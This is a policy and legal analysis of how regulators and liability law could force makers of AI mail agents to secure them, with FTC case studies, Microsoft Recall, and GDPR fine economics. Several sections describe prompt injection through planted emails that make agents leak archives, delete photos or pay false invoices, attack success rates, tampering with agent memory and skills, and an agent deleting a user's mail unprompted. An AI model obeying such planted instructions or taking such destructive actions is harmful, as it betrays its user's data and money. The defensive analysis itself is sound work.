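According to the FTC, SpyFone sold apps that let a buyer secretly monitor the photos, text messages, browsing and location on another person's phone. The company protected this data poorly, and in August 2018 a hacker obtained personal data about some 2,200 people. The FTC (2021) alleged that SpyFone then broke a promise to investigate the breach with outside help.

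The settlement banned the company and its chief executive from the surveillance business. The FTC had brought one earlier case against such apps but had never before imposed a ban, according to *FTC Bans Stalkerware App Company from the Surveillance Business*, a note by the law firm Hunton. A ban removes the danger completely, but it suits a product with few legitimate uses. The FTC could hardly justify one against mail agents, which people install on their own computers to save time.

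SpyFone also had to delete the data and warn the owners of the monitored phones. The duty to warn may be more useful for agents, because the phones' owners, like the woman's correspondents, had not chosen the software. An order against an agent's maker could also require it to warn correspondents, at least where it can identify them.

Avast sold antivirus software and browser extensions that it promised would protect users from online tracking. From at least 2014 it collected users' browsing histories and sold them to more than 100 companies through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. In February 2024 the FTC announced a settlement in which Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. The order banned Avast from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also required the company to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any algorithms derived from it, and to run a privacy programme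 with outside assessments.

Like users of AI agents, Avast's users willingly installed software that needed deep access to do its job. The FTC objected to how the company later used that access. The FTC's order, like the commitments the Irish regulator obtained on training data, restricts how a company may use the data it sees but doesn't stop criminals from getting that data.

### Which remedies would have prevented the fault

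The last column of the table gives the likely effect if each remedy had been in force before the company did anything wrong.

| Remedy | Companies | Likely effect on the original fault |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Sony BMG, Sears, Lenovo; Avast for some data | Prevents secret installation or tracking, but leaves security flaws in place |
| Deletion of data | Sony BMG (some), Sears, SpyFone, Avast | Follows the fault, and cannot recover copies that others hold |
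| Removal tools or help | Sony BMG, Sears, Lenovo | Mostly follows the fault, but prevents software from trapping users |
| Security programme | Lenovo, Zoom; Avast had to run a privacy programme | Could have caught Lenovo's flaws and Zoom's bypass before release |
| Outside assessments | Lenovo, Zoom, Avast | Could have revealed missing checks, though perhaps up to two years late |
| Payment | Sony BMG (repairs), Avast ($16.5 million); Lenovo paid the states | Follows the fault, but may deter other companies |
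| Ban | SpyFone (surveillance); Avast (selling browsing data for advertising) | Prevents the fault by ending the activity |

For an ordinary product with a security flaw, the best of these requirements is the programme with a review before release, but outsiders seldom learn how well it works. Lenovo and Zoom had to send the FTC only their first assessments. They keep the later ones and hand them over if the FTC asks.

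Companies had usually fixed the product in response to publicity before the FTC settled the case. Computerwoche's *Sony settles with FTC on rootkit fracas* reports that when the researcher Mark Russinovich exposed XCP, Sony first denied there was a problem and eventually released a removal program. By the January 2007 settlement, Sony BMG had stopped putting the software on its CDs, according to CDRinfo. Lenovo stopped shipping Superfish's program about a day after researchers published the flaws, two and a half years before its settlement. Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, within days of press reports about it and four years before the FTC acted.

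Zoom removed its hidden server in July 2019, soon after a researcher wrote about it, and Apple deleted the remaining copies through an automatic update. Zoom settled with the FTC sixteen months later. EPIC's *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, which the campaign group sent to the FTC in July 2019, alleged that Zoom had known of the vulnerabilities for several months and acted only when they became public.

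The law still had some effect. Companies may respond quickly to bad publicity partly because they expect to be sued, and the later orders govern what they release for the next twenty years. But companies usually made the first correction only after someone outside found the fault. Researchers can also find faults in agents by sending them malicious emails, as PromptArmor's demonstration with Claude Cowork showed, but an attack that works once in a thousand attempts will be harder to detect.

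### Microsoft Recall: a redesign without an order

Microsoft redesigned Recall, a product much more like an agent, before any regulator had issued an order. Recall, announced in May 2024, is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can later search for anything they have seen. For example, a user could type "brown leather shoes" to find a pair they had noticed in an online shop days earlier.

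Critics called Microsoft's Recall feature spyware, and within days of its announcement Britain's data regulator, the ICO, asked the company to explain its safeguards. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Recall Triggers Enquiry From UK Data Regulator* quotes the ICO as saying that companies must "rigorously assess and mitigate risks" to people's rights before they release a product.

According to UKTN's *UK privacy watchdog examining Microsoft's AI screenshot tool*, Microsoft said that users had to opt in and could exclude apps and websites, and that the images were encrypted and never left the computer. But under the original plan, Recall would have been on after set-up unless the user turned it off. The encryption protected the data if a laptop was stolen, but Windows unlocked the data for anyone who was signed in, and so for any malicious program running in that person's account. The security researcher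 Kevin Beaumont reported that Recall kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database. In early June another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool that copied the database's contents.

On 7 June, less than three weeks after the announcement, Microsoft said it would leave Recall off by default, require users to prove their identity, and decrypt the data only when they did so. A week later it postponed the release. Recall reached the general public in April 2025, about ten months late.

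According to Microsoft's documentation, the resulting version of Recall saves nothing until the user opts in. Users must register a face or fingerprint, and must confirm their identity before opening Recall or viewing screenshots. A security chip protects the encryption keys, and only software in an isolated part of the system can use them. A filter, on by default, is meant to keep Recall from saving sensitive information. Recall is available but switched off on home computers, and it is not installed on employer-managed computers unless the employer allows it.

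Researchers probably deserve most of the credit for Microsoft's changes in June. The changes dealt with the specific weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated, and Microsoft announced them within days of the release of Hagenah's tool. The ICO had asked its questions earlier, but its public statement made only general demands for transparency and restraint.

Concern about large customers probably influenced Microsoft too. That April, an official American review had severely criticised the company's security after Chinese hackers read government officials' email. Microsoft's president had to answer questions in Congress about those security failings on the day the company postponed Recall. Microsoft also chose a stricter default for employers' computers, which suggests it was thinking about its business customers.

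As far as is publicly known, the ICO's enquiries led to no fine, no formal order and no finding that Recall had broken the law. The ICO may have achieved more in private, so its influence is hard to rule out. Kevin Robertson of the security company Acumen had told Silicon UK that the enquiry was "unlikely to make any real difference", and he may have been right. He also said that Recall might be on by default, which turned out to be wrong.

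The episode is encouraging because Microsoft made the changes even though they delayed a main selling point of a new line of computers and made it less convenient to use. But few makers of agents depend as heavily as Microsoft does on the trust of governments and large companies.

### What would carry over to agents

The terms of Lenovo's order would suit an agent on a laptop fairly well. They cover the content of a consumer's messages and files wherever the software reads them, even if the company never receives a copy. They also require the company to consider the risk that this information will be disclosed, lost, altered or destroyed, so the same terms would cover the leaked archive and the deleted photos. They apply less clearly to the false invoice, but the order also mentions "misuse", which could include using the woman's bank details to pay a criminal.

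The FTC would have to change some of the exclusions in its Lenovo order to apply the same terms to AI agents. The security programme required of Lenovo excludes operating systems and any software bundled with them, so the same wording would not cover an agent that came as part of Windows. Lenovo also doesn't need special consent for software that sends data only to perform a task the user has requested, and most of what a mail agent does fits that exception.

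Zoom's order could help regulate how agents handle approval prompts. A maker that designed its agent to click "Allow" whenever a browser showed a security warning would be doing much what Zoom did, and would have to offset the risk. But the rule covers software designed to bypass a safeguard, so it would not clearly apply if the agent clicked "Allow" because of instructions in an email. The FTC would then have to rely on the order's more general duty to assess and control risks.

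The removal requirements would also need updating. Sony BMG had to remove its files from customers' computers, which was enough for a program that existed only there. If a user deletes an agent from her laptop, the permission she gave it to use her mailbox may remain active with her mail provider, and anyone who has stolen the agent's access key may still be able to use that key. A removal tool for agents should cancel those permissions too.

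The harder problem is that all six companies had concealed something. Sony BMG and Zoom hid software, Sears buried its description of the tracking, and SpyFone hid its apps from the people they monitored. Lenovo and Avast failed to tell customers what their software did with their traffic or browsing data. So the FTC could start with deception or lack of consent, even where it also found poor security. An honest agent maker can tell the user exactly what the agent will read and change, and she may well agree to all of it. Her consent doesn't cover the electrician's instructions, but it removes the easiest part of the FTC's case.

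Lenovo and Zoom could also correct their faults without giving up their main product. Lenovo's laptops worked without Superfish's advertisements, and Zoom's users only had to click once more to join a meeting. A mail agent, however, has to read strangers' messages. To win a similar case against the agent's maker, the FTC would have to identify a safeguard that still lets the agent read them, such as holding payments to new recipients, and show that it would have worked.

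## How far agents can be secured, and what the law then demands

A regulator that wanted a mail agent to hold payments or filter its mail would need evidence that these safeguards work, and developers have begun to publish some. In tests from 2026, the best-protected agents stopped nearly every attack, while others failed often. No developer has shown that its agent resists every attack, so a legal duty to secure agents has to account for a weakness that developers can reduce but not eliminate.

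### What the tests of 2026 found

A system card is the report a developer issues on how it tested a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic describes tests in which attackers planted instructions in material the agent would read during a task. These are the results with the model reasoning before it acts:

| Setting | Test | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
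| Mixed tasks | 28 scenarios, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% chance of a success | Tested without them |
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Using a browser, in Claude Cowork | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | None |

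The mixed tasks come from a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers. Its attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, take over a system or make an unwanted payment, so they cover all three of the woman's losses.

In the coding tests, only about one attempt in 180 worked, but attackers allowed 200 tries succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. They could also tune their attacks to the test and keep trying after repeated failures, which a real thief usually can't do. A thief can, however, send the same email to everyone. A single attempt on the mixed tasks succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an email worked that well against a million similar agents with no other safeguards, it would hijack about 2,000 of them.

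The browser test is the closest to the mail agent, since it ran inside a consumer product. No attack succeeded in its 129 scenarios, but the true success rate for such scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Cowork always runs with some protection, but the test did not measure it with only the basic protection.

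Progress has been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time, and an attacker given 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker given 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. By July, the comparable figure for Opus 5 was one scenario in 14, about 7%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did at least as well on every injection test in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026).

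Other companies' models did much worse on the mixed tasks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 20.0% of the time and the weakest version 43.9%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested rivals through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Even so, a start-up's choice of model could easily make a tenfold difference to its customers' risk.

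A newer or more powerful model is not always safer. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, criticises Anthropic for disclosing weaker injection defences "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Users may also get an answer from a different model than the one they chose. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, a safety filter can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which attackers beat far more often than Opus 5 when neither had safeguards. Anthropic does include this switch in its injection tests for Fable 5.1, and regulators should want products tested this way.

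Buyers can't make many such comparisons. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers publish about prompt injection. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use. OpenAI reported results for one, using known attacks, and Google reported none. Meta relied on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks.

OpenClaw fares worse. Wang and colleagues attacked a live installation running on four leading models from early 2026. Their attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average, and between 64% and 74% of the time once they had tampered with what the agent stores between tasks, such as its memory or skills. Those models are now out of date, but OpenClaw users can connect any model, including a cheap or old one, and nobody has to tell them how well it resists attacks.

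### What each defence costs the user

**Training.** Developers can train a model on planted instructions until it learns to ignore them. Users seem to give up little in return. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model is better at most work than Opus 5, costs 40% less to run and resists injection better. It is also much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse, which would help in a case like Summer Yue's, where the agent deleted mail without any attacker. Cheaper models are catching up too. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly matches Anthropic's leading models in some tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, though, it remains weaker than Anthropic's larger models, mostly when it operates a computer through the screen.

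But training can't settle every case, because users want the agent to follow some instructions in emails. If a user tells it to do what a school's email asks, it has to follow instructions someone else wrote. A model trained to ignore all such instructions would be safer but less helpful, and the published results don't measure the loss in helpfulness separately.

**Filters.** A filter is a second program that looks for signs of attack. Anthropic's auto mode uses one filter to inspect what the agent reads and another to block dangerous actions, so an attacker has to beat both. Microsoft also marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, a technique it calls spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

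The benefit of a second filter depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each filter misses 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 5% still get through. A false invoice is a worrying case because both filters could miss it. The email looks like an ordinary bill, and the payment looks like a routine part of the agent's job.

Filters cause delays and false alarms for the user. The browser results include successful attacks but not legitimate actions blocked by mistake. If a filter wrongly blocked one action in 200, an agent that took 40 actions a day would be blocked by mistake about once every five days. Some owners would tolerate that, but others would switch the filter off.

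Asking the user to confirm a risky action works however the attack is worded, provided the user reads the request. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves almost every request is less likely to notice a harmful one.

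If the model writes the confirmation prompt, the attacker may influence its wording. A prompt written by ordinary code can include the account number and a warning that she has never paid it before. If prompts appeared only for new recipients, she would see perhaps two a month instead of forty a day.

**Isolation.** A sandbox can reduce interruptions, because the agent needs no permission for harmless work inside it. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. But the agent can't use anything outside the sandbox. The woman's tax returns would be safe there, but her mailbox and photos would have to be inside for the agent to do its work. Blocking unknown internet addresses wouldn't fully protect the archive either, since data could still be sent out through the mail service.

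Agents that work in a browser tend to weaken the browser's isolation between websites. An ordinary browser stops one website from reading what another shows the user, but an agent reads both and can carry information between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) showed how an injection can exploit this to leak private data. Many of these agentic browsers were also weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the software they are built on, even though installing the updates would not make them less convenient to use.

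**Permissions outside the model.** The most dependable defences work even when the model fails to recognise an attack. If the mail service gives the agent a key that can read messages but not send them, the agent can't forward the archive, even if a malicious email instructs it to. Nannini and colleagues call this "privilege minimization outside the generative model", and they think a maker should start by making a complete inventory of what its agent can do, which systems and data it touches and whom it affects. However, an agent with a read-only key can't send replies either.

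*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a more flexible version called CaMeL. One model writes a plan from the user's request without reading the mail, and another reads the mail but can't take any action. Ordinary code then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against fixed rules before each step. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. The user therefore loses about one in twelve of the tasks her agent would otherwise have finished. Few other defences have had this loss measured.

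Wang and colleagues tested a much cruder version on OpenClaw. Locking the agent's memory and skill files blocked 97% of malicious changes, but it also stopped legitimate updates, so the agent could no longer learn its owner's preferences.

Even CaMeL's approach does not fully solve the false invoice problem. A genuine electrician's account number also arrives by email, so a rule against paying accounts named in emails would stop the agent from paying most new bills. The code can track that the number came from a stranger, but someone still has to decide whether to trust it. The practical options for payments are to ask the user, hold the money for a day or check the number against a list of known businesses.

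### Can a language model meet security law at all?

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that systems based on large language models cannot meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act or the EU's rules for critical infrastructure. This is a much stricter position than any regulator has taken. He is writing about developers who use such models to write or run security systems, not about consumer agents, but most of his reasoning would also apply to a mail agent.

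Ludvigsen starts from the ordinary norms of security engineering. Engineers should understand every component of a system and its possible weaknesses, and should not rely on secrecy. Most language models fail this test because outsiders can't inspect the training data and even the developer can't fully explain an answer. Engineers should also avoid components that often go wrong. For a system that handles thousands of queries a second, Ludvigsen considers an error rate above a couple of percent unacceptable, and he doubts that even 99% accuracy would be enough. He reads the same norms into Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, which he thinks requires more precision than language models have.

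Some of his evidence is out of date. He concludes from 2022 and 2023 studies of the coding assistant Copilot that language models are fit only for the simplest programming, but in September 2026 a tester of Opus 5.5 used it to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. His point about error rates holds up better, because even 0.2% is a lot when one email can go to a million people.

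The best reply is that the law applies to the product, not to the model inside it. Annex I requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, and engineers often build acceptable products from unreliable parts. Many companies, for example, require a second signature because office workers fall for false invoices. Ludvigsen accepts part of this. His solutions include secondary systems around the model and "simply not using such technology in certain situations". He also prefers symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. Such a program would be very bad at reading an electrician's email, but it could reliably enforce a rule that the agent never pays a new account without asking the user.

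This reply works only for decisions that someone can write a rule for. Code can check whether a recipient is new, but it can't easily tell whether a letter the user wants to forward contains a friend's secret. The maker still relies on the model's judgement for decisions like that, so Ludvigsen's objection that nobody fully understands this judgement still applies. Nannini and colleagues reach the similar but narrower conclusion that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the AI Act if its behaviour drifts over time in ways its maker can't trace. Most household agents aren't high-risk, but a maker whose model changes after release will have the same trouble keeping its risk assessment accurate.

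### Three legal tests for a weakness nobody can remove

Of the three laws, the GDPR leaves the most room for imperfect security. Article 32 requires only measures that are appropriate given the risk, the state of the art and the cost, so a maker can comply even if an attack succeeds. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treats the state of the art as the technology currently on the market and expects controllers to keep up with it. The published test results are legally useful because they help show what protection is available. In late 2025, Anthropic could present a 1% attack success rate against its browser extension as progress, though still a meaningful risk. A controller that released an agent with the same rate today would have to explain why it had not used better protection.

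The Board adds that a company's inability to pay is no excuse for breaking the law. A start-up could fairly choose a one-day hold on payments over an expensive filter that does the same job, but it could not justify having neither by saying it had spent its money on advertising.

The Cyber Resilience Act looks stricter because from December 2027 it bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The ban can therefore work only if authorities judge the whole product, not just the model.

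The test results help show whether the product as a whole has a known exploitable vulnerability. Attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios, so a manufacturer that sold it without safeguards would know of practical ways to exploit it. With auto mode, no attack succeeded in the same test, and the manufacturer could reasonably argue that it knew of no exploitable vulnerability at release. It would still have to deal promptly with any that researchers found later.

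The word "known" could discourage testing, because a company that publishes four sets of results gives the authorities more evidence to use against it than a company that publishes none. The Act limits this problem by requiring manufacturers to assess risks and test their products regularly. A manufacturer that had never tested its mail agent with a malicious email could hardly claim to have met those requirements.

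Under the Product Liability Directive, even a careful maker can be liable. The directive has a defence for undiscoverable flaws, but it is unlikely to help. In 1997, the Court of Justice explained that the same defence in the older directive depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not on what companies in the industry usually know. Prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022, so a maker can't claim that the weakness was undiscoverable, even if it is unable to remove it.

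In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a closely parallel English case under the older directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for it. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it didn't matter whether anyone could have avoided the infections. The defence for undiscoverable flaws was no longer available once the risk was known.

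If courts treated agents in the same way, every successful injection that destroyed a user's photos could lead to liability, however good the safeguards. Makers have two decent arguments against this. The judge in the blood case agreed that people don't expect protection from dangers they know about and accept, such as those of alcohol, and a maker could argue that the risk of injection has become one of these. That argument is plausible for programmers but much less so for a woman who bought an agent to sort her bills. Makers could also rely on *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), in which another English judge held that a court may consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Neither ruling binds courts in the EU, so the question will probably remain open until a case reaches the Court of Justice.

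### One agent without a payment prompt and one with it

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical mail agents in 2028. Each agent runs on the user's laptop, but the company's servers process the mail, so all three laws apply. Both agents have filters that stop most prompt injections. The first agent pays any invoice that seems genuine, while the second asks the user before paying a new recipient, using a question written by ordinary code rather than by the model.

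| Legal test | No prompt before payments | Prompt before payments to new recipients |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: appropriate security | Hard to defend, since a prompt is cheap and well known | Probably appropriate as far as payments are concerned |
| Cyber Resilience Act: no known exploitable vulnerability | Probably fails | Probably passes, if the prompt shows the real account |
| Product Liability Directive: expected safety | Probably defective, with no defence that the flaw was undiscoverable | Uncertain |

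The first company could argue that its filters stop 99% of attacks and that customers dislike prompts. Under the GDPR, a court would weigh that argument against the burden of a prompt that interrupts the user perhaps twice a month, and the company would have to prove that leaving it out was appropriate. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the authorities could point out that the only safeguard against a convincing email triggering a payment is a filter that the company knows to be imperfect. None of the three laws specifically requires a prompt, and the company would be in a stronger position if it held new payments for a day and let the user cancel them.

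If the second company's prompt shows a new account number and the woman approves it without looking, the company has a good argument that its security was appropriate and that the fraud succeeded because of her mistake. She can answer that the false invoice was designed to look genuine and that an account number alone would mean nothing to her. A court might then compare the prompt with what banks already do. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer. If the agent hid or clicked past the bank's warning of a mismatch, the second company would be in much the same position as the first.

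Product liability makes less difference to this pair than the table suggests, because the directive doesn't cover the lost money. A finding that the first agent was defective would help the woman only if the same email had also destroyed her photos.

The payment prompt would not protect the second company if the email made its agent forward her archive. A court or authority would examine the forwarding separately, and would ask why the company had its agent check with her before sending €400 to a stranger but not before sending fifteen years of letters.

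## Whether the penalties exceed the cost of securing an agent

The company whose agent pays any genuine-looking invoice would have a weak case in court. It may still leave out the payment prompt if losing the case would cost less than adding the prompt. A company that considers only money will make its agent more secure when doing so costs less than the resulting fall in its expected penalties. An expected penalty is the amount the company would have to pay, multiplied by the chance that harm occurs, someone detects it and traces it to the agent, and a regulator or court then acts.

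Companies also have reasons besides the penalties to secure their agents. Managers often obey the law because it is the law, and bad publicity or higher insurance premiums can cost money too. The calculation leaves these out to show how much the penalties can achieve on their own.

### Three developers

All the figures for these three developers are assumptions, except the legal limits on fines. A large company has a worldwide turnover of €60 billion, so the GDPR allows a fine of up to 2% of that, or €1.2 billion, for poor security. Better security for its agent would cost €50 million a year, or €2 for each of its 25 million European users. This spending pays for itself only if it cuts the yearly chance of the maximum fine by at least about 4.2 percentage points, because 4.2% of €1.2 billion is about €50 million.

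Suppose hardening reduces the yearly chance of a serious leak from 30% to 10%. If regulators learn of half the leaks and fine the company for one in five of those, the chance of a fine falls from 3% to 1%. With a €1.2 billion fine, that reduces expected fines by €24 million a year, which is less than hardening costs, so the company saves money by leaving its agent as it is. If regulators instead fined it for half the leaks they learned of, the same hardening would reduce the chance of a fine by 5 percentage points and expected fines by €60 million, more than it costs.

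The second developer is a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, so the GDPR's fixed ceiling of €10 million applies instead of 2% of turnover. If hardening costs €1 million a year, it has to cut the chance of the maximum fine by 10 percentage points to pay for itself. That expense is 5% of the start-up's turnover, compared with less than 0.1% for the large company. The €10 million ceiling also deters the start-up less than its size suggests, because the start-up probably couldn't pay that much and regulators have to keep fines proportionate.

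The third developer is a volunteer who writes an open-source agent and gives it away. He probably faces no penalty under the GDPR, the product liability directive or the Cyber Resilience Act, so securing the agent wouldn't save him any money. Even if a court ordered him to compensate users, he would have no assets to pay them with.

From December 2027, fines under the Cyber Resilience Act could lower both companies' thresholds. Regulators are unlikely to impose the maximum fine under both laws for a single flaw, but if they did, the large company would need a cut of only 1.9 points and the start-up a cut of 4 points.

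Companies can also choose how much security to buy. In Frailey's (2024) model, from *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, buying S units of security lowers the chance of a breach from r to r/(S + 1), so each unit helps less than the one before. If a breach costs the company L and each unit of security costs c, its total expected cost is cS + rL/(S + 1), which is lowest when S + 1 equals the square root of rL/c.

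Suppose a company faces a 20% chance of a breach that would do €100 million of damage, and security costs €200,000 a unit. If the company bears all the damage, it buys nine units for €1.8 million, which reduces the chance to 2%. If it bears only a tenth of the damage, it buys about 2.2 units for about €430,000, which reduces the chance to 6.3% and leaves its users with about three times the risk.

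Frailey took the formula from a 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in which a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on security. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), a later version raises that limit by as much as 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. If a maker expects leaks to cost it €1 million a year and everyone else €9 million, it should spend at most €370,000 if only its own losses count, and €3.7 million if everyone's do.

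### What regulators have fined

Actual fines are usually far below the ceilings. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026), based on the law firm's database of GDPR fines, counts 2,685 fines up to 1 March 2026. They total about €6.11 billion, an average of €2.28 million. But the ten largest make up €4.2 billion, and the other 2,675 average about €710,000.

CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2025) counted 418 fines for inadequate security, averaging €2.0 million. The two largest, €265 million and €251 million, both went to Meta. Without them, the average would be roughly €770,000. The table shows how much hardening would have to reduce the yearly chance of a fine of each size to recoup its cost. "Never" means that hardening would cost more than the fine, even if it prevented one that was otherwise certain.

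| Size of the fine | Large company, €50 million of hardening | Start-up, €1 million of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under the 2% tier | 4.2 points | 10 points |
| Largest security fine so far, €265 million | 19 points | Above its ceiling |
| Average security fine, €2.0 million | Never | 50 points |
| Average without Meta's two, about €770,000 | Never | Never |

The last two rows understate the penalty for the large company, since a huge company with a serious leak would face more than the average. Fines in early 2026 included €15 million for the French telecoms company Free and €5 million for France Travail, the national employment agency, according to Solicitors Journal's *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead* (2026). Both are less than the €50 million cost of hardening.

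Meta's €251 million fine is the most relevant to agents because most of it was for breaking Article 25, on design and defaults. In 2018 attackers used a flaw in a Facebook feature to steal the digital keys to about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. The fine was about €84 per affected European account, but only about a tenth of the 2% ceiling, and the Irish regulator imposed it six years after the breach. A company that discounts future costs by 8% a year would have valued it at about €158 million when the breach happened.

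The chance of a fine is harder to estimate. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026) reports an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe, or about 162,000 a year. CMS's database grew by 440 fines in roughly the same period. That would be one fine for about every 370 notifications even if every fine had followed a notified breach, and fewer than a fifth of the fines in CMS's 2025 count were for security.

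This ratio probably understates the risk to a careless developer. Many notified breaches are minor, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, and a regulator would take a leak of a million mailboxes far more seriously. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026), the true number of cases is also likely to be significantly higher than its database shows. However, the ratio leaves out leaks that nobody notices.

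Companies can also get fines reduced. In 2019 the German federal data-protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because callers could obtain customers' details by giving a name and date of birth. A court in Bonn agreed that this was inadequate security but cut the fine to €900,000. Britain's ICO announced in 2019 that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a hack, but the final fine was £20 million. The largest reversal so far came in March 2026, when a Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746 million fine and sent the case back to the regulator, though that case concerned advertising rather than security. CMS says companies regularly challenge large fines, so a developer's lawyers will probably advise it to expect to pay less than a regulator first announces.

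### What victims receive

Compensation could add to the fines, but individual awards are small and few people claim them. Suppose an agent leaks the emails of a million European users, and each could recover €100, the sum Germany's highest civil court suggested for loss of control over data. The developer would pay €1 million if 1% of them claimed, but €100 million if a consumer organisation won compensation for all of them.

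In the Facebook case behind that €100, strangers had collected data from about 533 million accounts, some 6 million of them German. Meta's €265 million fine was for the same leak. At €100 each, the German users alone would be owed about €600 million, more than twice the fine. A German consumer association has brought a collective action against Meta over the leak. The rules on when people can claim for non-material damage, such as distress, are still developing, and DLA Piper notes several important European rulings in 2025.

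American companies have typically paid little per record. The home-improvement chain Home Depot agreed to pay consumers $19.5 million after hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014, or about 35 cents a card. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million for a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, or under $4 each, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. The data broker ChoicePoint paid far more, about $160 per person, but its breach involved only 163,000 people.

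Small awards may still give developers enough reason to add cheap safeguards. Suppose a flaw in the start-up's agent permanently deletes the photos of 10,000 users, who could each claim €80 in recovery costs. If all of them claim, the start-up owes €800,000, so a recycle bin that costs €20,000 a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of such a deletion by 2.5 percentage points. If only one in ten claims, the bin has to cut the chance by 25 points. The start-up might well add the bin in either case, since without one it is hard to stop an agent from deleting things by mistake. But it would not spend €1 million on testing for prompt injection to avoid any plausible number of €80 claims.

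### Whether companies respond to the law

Judging by typical fines, data-protection law would add little to a purely calculating company's spending on security, but British companies seem to have responded more strongly. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) compared job advertisements in industries with more and less exposure to the ICO's enforcement, within the same local areas. From 2015 the ICO no longer had to prove substantial damage or distress before imposing certain fines. Over the next few years, the share of advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% in the more exposed industries, relative to the others. After the maximum fine rose in 2018, from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, the effect grew to as much as 52%.

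This is some of the best evidence that penalties change spending, but it doesn't prove that security improved, since a company can hire more security staff and still have leaks. The 2015 reform also amended rules on electronic communications, so it is only loosely linked to data security. The rise was concentrated in companies that relied heavily on data, and companies with plenty of cash responded more. In the exposed industries, the entry rate of new firms fell by up to 12% and the exit rate rose by up to 13%. Ferguson's worry that detailed rules protect incumbents may therefore apply to large fines too.

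Fear of an unusually large fine may explain why companies did more than the averages would justify. A head of security interviewed for *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021), a study of the GDPR's effect on businesses, said that the law "focused people's minds" on the possibility of a leak bringing down the company. Another regarded breaches as inevitable and kept records of risks and controls so that the company could show a regulator it had spent a proportionate amount. That is sensible, but a company could improve its records this way without improving its safeguards.

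The evidence on actual breaches is mixed. The University of East Anglia announced research showing that American companies subject to the GDPR became less likely to report a breach after the law took effect, mainly because they reported fewer cases of hacking and malware. Either better security or a greater reluctance to admit breaches would explain this.

Frailey avoided that problem by studying stolen data that criminals traded online between 2017 and 2023. Breaches from countries under the GDPR fell by about 60% relative to other countries. The number of stolen records did not fall measurably, because collections of stolen data were nearly 70% larger in the long run. Frailey's explanation is that better security and smaller stores of data made minor targets less worthwhile, so a larger share of the remaining breaches came from valuable ones. If so, a popular mail agent would remain a worthwhile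 target, because a single attack could work on millions of mailboxes.

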